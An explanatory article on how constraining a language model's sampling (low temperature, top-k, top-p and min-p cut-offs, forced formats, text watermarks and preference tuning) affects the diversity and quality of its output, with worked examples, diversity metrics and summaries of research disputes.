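# What constraining a language model's sampling costs in the diversity and quality of its output

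## How a language model chooses words, and how the choice can be constrained

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or the start of a letter, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one at random in proportion to those likelihoods, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all write this way. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. The people who run the models may constrain the choice for many reasons, such as to make answers more predictable, put them in a format that other software can read, produce answers that users like better, or add a hidden mark that identifies the text as machine-made. Researchers have studied for years how much these constraints reduce the diversity and quality of the output, and many users have also taken an interest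 since the summer of 2026.

### From scores to a random draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a number, its position in a fixed vocabulary. Current vocabularies reach about 250,000 entries, according to Raschka's lecture *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*. The model uses these numbers to compute a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. In Raschka's example, the prompt is "The capital of Germany is", and entry 19,846, "Berlin", has the highest score.

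Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so they cannot serve directly as the odds in a lottery. A function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called the temperature, it reads

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's scores unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it.

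A small example, from the blog explainer *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (2026), will do for most of what follows. The prompt is "My favorite fruit is", and only four tokens are in the running: mango at 65%, banana at 20%, coconut at 10% and papaya at 5%. Scores of 2.56, 1.39, 0.69 and 0 would give that distribution, because their exponentials are very nearly 13, 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 20. Changing the temperature has this effect:

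| | Score | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mango | 2.56 | 65% | 88.9% | 45.0% |
| banana | 1.39 | 20% | 8.4% | 24.9% |
| coconut | 0.69 | 10% | 2.1% | 17.6% |
| papaya | 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| Entropy | | 1.42 bits | 0.61 bits | 1.83 bits |

The order of the fruits never changes, only the distances between them. As the temperature approaches zero, mango takes everything.

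Entropy, in the bottom row, measures how undecided a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If one token is certain, the entropy is zero. Four equally likely fruits would give 2 bits, the maximum for four options. Two raised to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices. For the fruits at $T = 1$, that number is about 2.7, so the choice is as uncertain as an even choice among 2.7 fruits. When Raschka drew 10,000 times from a distribution that heavily favored "Berlin" as the capital of Germany, he got "Berlin" 9,997 times and nonsense the other three. The entropy there is close to zero, so a constraint can remove very little choice.

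After each draw, the software appends the chosen token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating this until the model produces a token that means "end". An early choice therefore affects everything after it. A sentence that begins with "papaya" will continue differently from one that begins with "mango". Each choice also multiplies the number of possible texts. Raschka gives a three-sentence weather report with seven places where either of two words would do, which allows 128 versions. If the two words are equally likely at each place, the choices carry seven bits of information, one for each place.

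To draw a word, the sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per fruit, each as long as that fruit's probability. Mango covers 0 to 0.65, banana 0.65 to 0.85, coconut 0.85 to 0.95 and papaya 0.95 to 1. The sampler then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the fruit whose segment contains it, so 0.31 gives mango and 0.97 gives papaya.

That number is usually not random in the sense that a die roll is. A pseudo-random generator, which is a fixed piece of arithmetic, computes it from a starting value, the seed. The numbers that come out show no visible pattern, but the same seed always brings back the same sequence. In principle a fixed seed makes the whole text repeatable. (In practice other things can intrude: Raschka fixed the seed in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and still did not always get the same text twice.)

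"Papaya has a 5% chance" is a statement about many seeds. Under any one seed, the chance is either 1 or 0. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* uses this to argue that predictability alone does not damage a text, since nobody thinks a seeded generator makes writing worse. That seems right for a single answer. But if a service restarted its generator from the same seed at every request, everyone who typed the same prompt would get the same answer. The model could have written that answer anyway, and its probabilities would be unchanged, but there would be no variety among the answers to that prompt.

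### Three places where a constraint can act

In *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) sorted watermarks (hidden marks that let a detector recognize machine-written text) by whether they alter the model's training, the computing of scores or the draw. Other constraints can be sorted the same way.

An operator can change the probabilities before each draw without changing the model. Temperature does this, as do cut-offs, which remove the least likely tokens, and forced formats, which rule out any token that would break a required syntax, such as that of a data file. A probability-shifting watermark adds a bonus to the scores of some tokens according to a secret rule, so that those tokens appear unusually often. Because probabilities add up to 1, raising one token's probability lowers the others'. For example, adding 0.69 to papaya's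 score doubles its weight from 1 to 2, which raises its probability from 5% to 9.5% and lowers mango's from 65% to 61.9%.

A watermark can also leave the probabilities unchanged and replace only the source of randomness. Mango keeps its 65%, but the number that picks the fruit comes from, for instance, a secret key combined with the preceding words. This is a randomness-replacing watermark, and Claude's is one, according to Anthropic. *From Trade-off to Synergy* (2025), which proposes a way of combining watermarks, also distinguishes methods that alter the scores from methods that alter only the sampling step. The distinction matters when judging how a watermark affects diversity and quality. One can check directly which words become more or less likely when a watermark changes the distribution, but when it only replaces the randomness, one has to check whether separate draws still differ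 from each other as freely as before.

Finally, training changes the scores by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that turn a prompt into scores. Preference tuning adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. Training can also put a watermark into the weights. Liu and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open model can delete code that runs after the scores are computed, so a watermark meant to survive in an open model has to be trained in.

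Preference tuning happens before the model writes and changes the distribution it computes, from which words are then drawn in the ordinary way. Strictly speaking, it therefore does not constrain sampling. Temperature, forced formats and both sorts of watermark do, because they act while the model writes, and an operator can switch them off for the next request.

Preference tuning still belongs in the comparison, mainly because its effect is so large. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) averages the entropy per token over the length of an output and converts it into an effective number of choices, as with the 2.7 fruits above, called the branching factor. Alignment tuning, the family of training methods that includes preference tuning, typically divided the branching factor by two to five. At the opening tokens of an answer, the drop could be as steep as from 12 to 1.2. The paper suggests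 that tuned models respond so weakly to temperature and similar settings because they have so few effective choices left to constrain.

The same finding complicates tests of the other constraints. When an experimenter compares a chat model's answers with and without a watermark, tuning has already narrowed the baseline distribution. If the two sets of answers look equally varied, that result may not hold for a model whose output is more varied to begin with.

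### The dispute of August 2026

This was mostly a subject for specialists until Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said that Claude's text would carry a watermark worldwide. Euronews reported this by 11 August in *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026), and three days later Anthropic explained in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the reason was the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, paragraph 2 of *Article 50*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, has required providers to ensure that what their systems generate is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The paragraph exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing, and it requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. It does not mention word choice, but providers have few other ways to mark text. Edwards (2026)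 notes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that signed metadata, which works well for images, disappears as soon as someone pastes the text into a plain editor. Invisible characters are little better, because software that standardizes characters removes them, as Liu and colleagues observe. The words themselves survive copying, so the duty to label text became, in practice, a constraint on how a model draws its tokens.

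Many organizations besides Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice on marking and labelling. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 266 by 18 November. The Commission stresses that Article 50 is mandatory even though signing the code is voluntary. Signing gives an organization a recognized way to show that it complies. Anthropic itself chose to apply its mark worldwide, saying it had no durable way to limit the mark by region. OpenAI described a different approach in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company planned to mark ChatGPT and Codex text only in the EU, while business customers using its models through the API could switch the mark on in any country.

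Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to the much older Opus 3. For six of the older models, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the temperature or the cut-offs. The watermark and these settings constrain the same draw, and evidently they can interfere with each other.

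Many of the early complaints were about reputation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts might end up with those drafts marked as AI text, and Edwards describes fiction writers who feared for their reputations. The technology writer John Gruber objected to the effect on the writing itself. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes him as calling it unacceptable for a tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" in order to plant hidden clues. Anthropic says its method has no practical effect on the quality or content of what Claude writes. Keyvan reports that many of those who answered Gruber asked how anyone would define or measure quality.

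Suppose a model asked to name a fruit answers "mango" 65% of the time, and a service turns the temperature down so far that it always answers "mango". Someone who asks once gets the most likely answer and has no reason to complain. A judge who compares that answer with one from the unconstrained model will find the same word 65 times in 100. But a person who asks ten times, hoping for ideas, gets only one. If a million people ask once each, about 350,000 of them get "mango" where they would have got something else, and none of them can tell from their own answer. Some of the loss may also reach people who never used the model, such as those who read the texts it produces or collect them to train the next model. Measuring the loss from a constraint therefore requires specifying who it affects and whether it shows in a single answer or only across many.

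## What diversity and quality mean for a set of outputs

Diversity is a property of a set, and four kinds of set matter for language models: the sentences within one text, the answers one model gives to one prompt, the texts that different people get from the same model, and the outputs of different models. A set of one kind can be diverse when another is not. For example, if a service always gives "mango" as its answer, its answers don't vary, even if each one is a lively paragraph that never repeats a word. The items in each set can be alike in wording, structure or meaning. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

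| | Same wording | Same structure | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one text | "truly" in every sentence | every paragraph opens with a question | one point made three times |
| Between answers to one prompt | every story begins "It was raining" | every story has five short scenes | every story ends in a reconciliation |
| Between users of one model | "passionate" in every cover letter | every letter closes with a list of strengths | every applicant claims the same strength |
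| Between models | all call the city "vibrant" | all use bullet points under headings | all recommend the same museum |

Outputs can easily be similar in meaning but not in wording, or the reverse. "My train was late" and "The railway let me down again" offer the same excuse in different words. "My train was late" and "My visa was late" offer different excuses but share three of their four words.

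Diversity can also rise at one of the four levels while falling at another. If a service sends every bakery the same list of ten slogans, each list is varied, but all the bakeries choose from the same slogans. If the service instead sends one slogan at a time and ties its random seed to the customer's account, a bakery that asks ten times gets the same slogan ten times, while a hundred bakeries get many different ones. Two models can also differ from each other when neither is varied, as when one always answers "mango" and the other always answers "papaya". If both drew from the same four fruits with the same odds, each would be more varied, but a reader could no longer tell the models apart by their answers.

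### What the common measures count

Measures of wording usually count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The measure distinct-n, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies it to sets of ten answers, pools the n-grams from all the answers:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Here are three possible answers to a request for a line about time:

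- Time is a river.
- Time is a thief.
- The hours flow like water.

If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the river and thief sentences contain three word pairs each and the water sentence contains four, for a total of ten. "Time is" and "is a" occur twice, so there are eight different pairs, and distinct-2 is 8/10, or 0.8. Scoring two sentences at a time shows the measure's weakness. The river and thief sentences have four different pairs out of six, which gives 0.67. The river and water sentences have seven out of seven, the highest possible score, although they make much the same comparison.

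Distinct-n has two other faults. It falls as texts get longer, because common words repeat, so a corrected version divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from that many random draws. Distinct-n also combines repetition within an answer and similarity between answers in one score. The answers "rain rain rain rain" and "sun sun sun sun" together score only 2/8 on single words, although they share no words.

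Self-BLEU compares the answers with one another more directly. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures how many phrases, usually of up to four words, a translation shares with a reference translation. Self-BLEU treats each answer in turn as the translation and the others as references, then averages the scores, so a high result means low diversity. Self-BLEU still counts a paraphrase as a different answer.

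Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts about related things get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 for the same direction and around 0 for unrelated texts. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so they can score as similar even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts. Between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief, the median was 0.70 to 0.72.

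*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used similarities above 0.8 as evidence that models converge on the same ideas, but between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas also passed that mark. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after correcting for this. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) also found more similarity between two answers from one model than between answers by two people, with means of 0.857 and 0.657. The gap appeared in all 13 languages tested, and also under a measure that compares runs of four characters instead of embeddings.

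In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) instead count useful alternatives. They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. They labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 to train a classifier that sorts a set of *k* answers into groups. The score, distinct$_k$, is the number of groups, which would probably be two for the three lines about time. On the remaining 100 pairs, the classifier matched the human label 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix.

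A count of groups also ignores how unequal the groups are. Schaeffer's team collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to. There were 37 different comparisons, but 80.5% of the answers included a river. Converting the entropy of the shares into an effective number, as with the fruits, gives 6.2. This overstates the variety between answers, because 132 answers gave several metaphors each. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

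*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared diversity scores from n-grams, embeddings and a language model acting as judge. The scores correlated moderately, from 0.55 to 0.67, when used to compare methods of generating text, but agreed less on individual sets of ten answers. Any one of the three may be enough for choosing between two methods, but none should be the only basis for judging whether a particular set is varied.

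### Same meaning, different form

The largest attempt to separate the dimensions comes from Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They gave 18 models 279 open-ended prompts in English, collected at least 30 usable answers per model and prompt, and compared them on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. On each measure they computed three average distances: between two answers to the same prompt by one model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers to the same prompt by two models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between two answers picked at random from all prompts and models ($D_{\text{random}}$). Their score is

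$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

*N* is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs do. For embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, so *N* is 0.719/0.794, or about 0.905, the highest of all 25 values.

| Measure | What it compares | *N* |
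|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | content of the whole answer | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | content, sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | longest word sequence in common | 0.505 |
| BLEU | shared phrases | 0.341 |
| Header use | headings or no headings | 0.242 |
| Opening template | stock openings such as "Sure!" | 0.115 |
| Closing template | stock closings such as "I hope this helps" | 0.101 |

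The models wrote similar things, but with different words and writing habits. They would have seemed nearly interchangeable to someone who looked only at embeddings.

*N* is less informative at the bottom of the table. Random pairs mostly come from different prompts, so they are far apart on any measure that depends on topic. But stock closings hardly depend on the prompt, so a random pair differs about as much as two models do on one prompt, and *N* is low almost automatically. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use *N* only as a ranking. The raw distances are more informative there, with the distance between models (0.304) about three times the distance within one (0.100). The contrast between embeddings and BLEU is more reliable because both depend heavily on topic.

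When eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity, with three ratings per pair, meaning had the largest effect on their overall impression, but form had a separate effect. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with their ratings of meaning, compared with 0.606 for sentence matching, and did not correlate significantly with their ratings of form. In one pair, both answers explained what a "linear graph" is in mathematics. One was long, correct and divided under headings, while the other was short and gave a definition that its own example contradicted. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but the annotators rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5.

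Qiu's team also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 and found that diversity at two of the levels changed in opposite directions. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Measured by embeddings, however, the distance between models shrank by 10%. The models were fairly small, and their sizes varied from year to year, so these trends may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

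### Why a score for one answer cannot detect the loss

Quality, unlike diversity, is usually a score for a single answer. Raters mark an answer on a scale or pick the better of two. Jiang and colleagues used both methods, with 25 raters per item, and the raters often disagreed about which answer was better. A company can also use ratings from its users, as Google did to compare watermarked and ordinary answers from Gemini. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, many studies rely on a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to score answers.

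Jiang's team found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well among answers that people had rated about the same. This is partly because small errors matter more when the true scores are close together. When several answers are equally good, variety doesn't lower quality, but a reward model may still score one clearly above the others.

Even a perfect rater would miss lost diversity. If a model gives answer *y* with probability $q(y)$ and raters give that answer the score $r(y)$, the average rating is

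$$\bar r = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y)$$

Average ratings don't measure diversity. If every possible answer rates 8, the average is 8 whatever the answers' probabilities, so ten identical answers score the same as ten different ones, and collecting more ratings doesn't change this. If mango rates 8.1 and the other fruits 8, the service that always answers "mango" gets the highest average. Comparing answers in pairs doesn't measure diversity either, if each comparison is between one answer from each system.

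*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) makes this argument about both human ratings and judge models. It adds that perplexity, a score of how predictable a text is to another model, is worse because it tended to improve as the samples became more repetitive. Benchmarks often don't measure diversity either. Zhang and colleagues examined 67 papers that introduced benchmarks at two conferences in 2024 and 2025, and over 90% of them scored only a single or best answer. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites another researcher's study in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell 6.5-fold.

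The remedy is to score the set. *NoveltyBench* does so by imagining a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability *p*:

$$\text{utility}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, n_i\, u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{\,k-1}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of answer *i*, which shrinks with each answer because the user may already have stopped asking. $u_i$ is the answer's quality, scored from 1 to 10 based on a reward model, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it doesn't. With *p* at 0.8 and ten answers, the first answer has a weight of 0.224. Ten different answers rated 8 have a utility of 8, while ten identical ones with the same rating have a utility of 8 × 0.224, or about 1.8, because only the first counts.

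People can rate sets too, though their scores for quality and diversity may not be independent. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three raters judged each set of five stories on both. One method did relatively worse on diversity with the raters than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests this may be because readers hesitate to call a set of poor stories diverse, even when the stories differ.

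### How much variety there should be

Whether variety is useful depends on the task. A model that gives four different sums for 17 and 25 is unreliable, but a request for a story has many good answers. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into eight kinds by which differences between outputs are useful. A model should always name the same country when asked for the largest Spanish-speaking one. It may vary its method for counting the divisors of 196, but not the result. Riddles should differ in their creative elements, and advice in its point of view.

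Ignoring the task causes problems both in eliciting diversity and in measuring it. When Jain's team used higher temperatures or general instructions to be diverse, questions with a single right answer got two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. Generic measures of diversity also matched human judgment less well than judge models that were told which kind of difference counted for each task. Eleven people marked 105 pairs of answers as meaningfully different or not. The judge models' correlation with the majority view was 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.63 for vocabulary measures, 0.78 for embeddings and 0.60 for the *NoveltyBench* classifier. The gap is wide, though the sample was small, with 15 pairs per kind of task and every answer from GPT-4o.

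The choice of measure affects whether diversity seems to reduce quality. For GPT-4o, the same study found a large trade-off when it measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a reward model's scores, but almost none when both measures suited the task. That result deserves some caution because GPT-4o was instructed to produce the same differences that the judges then looked for. Weaker open models also showed a larger trade-off.

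For some questions, whether a model's answers should vary depends on whether it acts as one adviser or represents a range of opinion. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the best car to buy in 2023. One person asked repeatedly would probably name the same car each time, while a crowd would name many.

Calibration is a more exact standard. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, propose comparing the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution it should match. The target for a sum puts all the probability on one answer, while the target for a fair die puts one sixth on each face. Models often miss the target even when the prompt states it. For example, a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure correctly and still produce heads at a different rate.

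Unlike a diversity score, calibration can count too much variety as an error. Suppose a survey found that people's favorite fruits follow the earlier distribution: mango 65%, banana 20%, coconut 10% and papaya 5%. A simple measure of the gap between the target *p* and the model's distribution *q* is the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

A model that always answers "mango" is 0.35 away from the target in total variation. A model that names each fruit a quarter of the time has the highest possible entropy but is farther from the target, at 0.40. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, $\sum_y p(y)\log_2 (p(y)/q(y))$, reverses the order. It is 0.58 bits for the even spread and infinite for the constant "mango", because that model never gives three answers that people do give. Total variation counts all misplaced probability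 equally, while this divergence heavily penalizes the loss of rare answers.

Training can improve calibration. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw random numbers from stated distributions. The models' error typically fell by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution left out of training. Most models also improved on *NoveltyBench*, although some became worse at arithmetic.

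The harder problem is choosing the target. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) points out that nobody has a list of correct probabilities for an open-ended question. It measures how much of the range of valid answers a set covers, so it doesn't have to specify how often each answer should appear. Another option is to match how often people give each answer, but this requires human answers for comparison. For example, the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that uses it 80% of the time could be badly narrowed or quite faithful to what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts but didn't use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

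The obvious baseline for a constraint on sampling is what the same model would write without it. The comparison has to use the answers people actually receive, because checking only the model's probabilities would not reveal the problem with a service that restarts from the same seed at every request.

The unconstrained model is also an imperfect target. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and found that acceptable next tokens do not reliably rank above unacceptable ones. The models put too much probability on a few acceptable tokens, and the long tail of less likely tokens contains both acceptable and unacceptable ones. Any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must therefore discard some acceptable tokens or keep some unacceptable ones.

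## Low temperature, cut-offs and forced formats

Halving the temperature squares every token's weight. The four fruits have weights of 13, 4, 2 and 1 at T = 1, so at T = 0.5 they have 169, 16, 4 and 1. This raises mango's probability to 88.9% and lowers the entropy from 1.42 to 0.61 bits, or from 2.7 effective choices to about 1.5. If two people each ask for a fruit, the chance that they get the same one rises from 47.5% to 80%.

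The loss is much larger over a whole paragraph. Suppose a paragraph has 20 choices as open as the fruit question, and suppose the choices don't affect each other (in real text they do). Their entropies then add up, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the paragraph's entropy from 28.3 bits to 12.2, or from about 340 million effective versions to about 4,600. The version with the most likely option in all 20 places appears about once in ten paragraphs at T = 0.5, compared with once in 5,500 at T = 1.

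### Always taking the likeliest token

At T = 0 the temperature formula would divide by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This removes nearly all variety between answers. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2-Chat 70B for stories at a temperature of 0.001, and only one differed from the greedy story.

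Greedy decoding can also lower the quality of a single text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, which is small by today's standards, continue 5,000 web passages by up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, repeating some phrase at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Beam search, which tracks several candidate texts while looking for the most probable one overall, still produced loops in 29% of continuations.

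Holtzman's team found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, for nearly every phrase they tried. According to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), one repeated sentence is usually enough to make another repeat more likely, and the effect may be stronger for sentences that already had a high probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, and it has no random draw that could break the loop.

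Human text is far less predictable than greedy text, with a perplexity of 12.38 compared with 1.50 when measured by GPT-2's own predictions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that writers avoid stating the obvious, so good prose regularly departs from the most likely word. John Gruber makes a similar point in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, where he likens temperature 0 to smoothing all the noise out of a photograph.

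Newer models loop less easily, but the quality of long texts still declines, and low temperature is not the only reason. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forced ten open models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction by disabling the end-of-text token. At T = 1, the quality score from a judge model fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5.

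Low temperature can do harm even when every answer passes inspection. *CoT-Factory* (2026) used a model to write out the missing reasoning in records of AI agents at work, as training material for other models. At T = 0, only 67.3% of the cases produced an acceptable text within eight attempts, because new attempts repeated the old mistake. From T = 0.3 upward, most texts passed the quality check, yet raising the temperature further improved the models trained on them by 6.67 points on a benchmark. This is probably because the samples at higher temperatures covered more of the correct ways to explain a step. Checking each text separately does not measure that coverage.

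### Cutting off the tail

Sampling from the full distribution has the opposite problem. In the GPT-2 experiment, it produced text with a perplexity of 22.73, well above the human level, and much of that text was incoherent. Holtzman's team blamed the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are drawn too often. Even if each draw has only a 1% chance of producing a bad token, 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it.

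Cut-offs remove the tail before the draw. The three common rules all rank the tokens by probability, delete those below some point, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. They differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 2, mango and banana remain, at 76.5% and 23.5%.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking and stops as soon as the running total reaches *p*. With *p* = 0.9, mango and banana make 85% and coconut brings the total to 95%, so only papaya goes.
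- Min-p multiplies the top token's probability by a base value and deletes everything below the result. With a base of 0.1, the threshold is 6.5%, and again only papaya goes.

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however certain the model is. With k = 50, it would keep 49 wrong answers to the question about Germany's capital. Holtzman's team proposed top-p to avoid this, since it keeps fewer tokens when one dominates. But it also keeps more when a high temperature flattens the distribution. The table shows which fruits remain if the software applies the temperature before the cut-off.

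| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | mango, banana | mango, banana | mango, banana |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | mango, banana | mango, banana, coconut | all four |
| Min-p, base 0.1 | mango | mango, banana, coconut | all four |

Low temperature and cut-offs reinforce each other. At T = 0.5, banana has a probability of 8.4%, just under the min-p threshold of 8.9%, so a model that seems to be sampling always answers "mango". At T = 2, papaya returns under both top-p and min-p. Roush and colleagues point out that three widely used programs for running models (Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang) apply the temperature first. By default, llama.cpp applies the cut-offs first, which would keep papaya out at any temperature.

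At T = 1, removing papaya gives a total variation distance of only 0.05 from the original distribution, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, as it was for the constant "mango". But over the paragraph with 20 open places, the unconstrained model would avoid papaya throughout only 36% of the time, so the cut-off rules out nearly two thirds of the paragraphs the model would have written. Whether that loss matters depends on what was in the tail, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the tail mixes acceptable tokens with unacceptable ones.

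### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and claimed that it improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On school mathematics problems at T = 1.5, Mistral 7B got 18.4% right with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25%, min-p scored 26.3% at T = 2 while top-p fell to 6.5%. Fifty-four people also rated sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B, and the paper reported that min-p beat top-p on quality and diversity.

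Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. The original paper had left out a third of the raters' scores, those for plain sampling without any cut-off. At T = 1, in the setting meant to allow more diversity, min-p averaged slightly higher than plain sampling for both quality (8.02 against 7.96) and diversity (7.74 against 7.66). The original test had also pooled all the settings, including one with top-p at 0.1, which would leave only mango in the fruit example. When Schaeffer's team tested the more diverse settings separately, min-p was significantly better in five of 12 comparisons, and in just one after they corrected for the number of tests.

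Nguyen's team responded with a second human study and interpreted the results as confirmation. Schaeffer's team replied that min-p outscored the other rules only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. They also ran the mathematics problems on nine models in base and tuned versions, at 31 temperatures and with up to six cut-off values per rule. When each rule's settings were tuned equally, the rules' best scores were about the same.

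That sweep tests whether min-p raises the best score a user can reach, not whether it helps a user who insists on a high temperature. On the second question, later evidence favors min-p. Roush and colleagues, who include three of min-p's original authors, ran coding agents on 50 real software issues. At T = 1, top-p and min-p both solved 46%. At T = 1.5, min-p solved 48% and top-p solved none. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) also found that cut-offs improved accuracy only where temperature had already damaged it, and that lowering the temperature recovered most of the loss too. So min-p seems to be a good safeguard at high temperatures, but there is little evidence that it improves on ordinary sampling at the default temperature.

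Top-p collapses because its list of allowed tokens grows as the temperature rises. In one story by Llama 3.1 8B, the list grew from 4 tokens at T = 1 to 51,845 at T = 2, because it took that many to cover 90% of the flattened distribution. Smaller increases in temperature also do harm. At T = 1.3, accuracy on competition mathematics was 27.4% with top-p at 0.95 and 40.2% with top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score.

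Temperature scales all the scores by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature, and Roush and colleagues found that quality held up even at T = 2. But the median number of tokens kept was one, so at least half of the steps had only one token available, and raising the temperature could not change the output there. Their measures all score one answer at a time, so they would not show whether a rule produced much the same story at every request.

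### Does a higher temperature make a model more creative?

Peeperkorn's team tested the common description of temperature as a language model's creativity setting, using a single prompt, "Write a story.", at seven temperatures up to 2. Thirty-six people each rated five stories from a set of 31 on five-point scales. For each full unit of temperature, novelty rose by 0.31 points and the stories became 0.24 points harder to follow. Over the full range, that would add about 0.6 points of novelty and half a point of difficulty. An analysis of 100 stories per temperature suggested that higher temperatures mostly made unusual stories appear sooner, and that the model could have written them at lower temperatures too.

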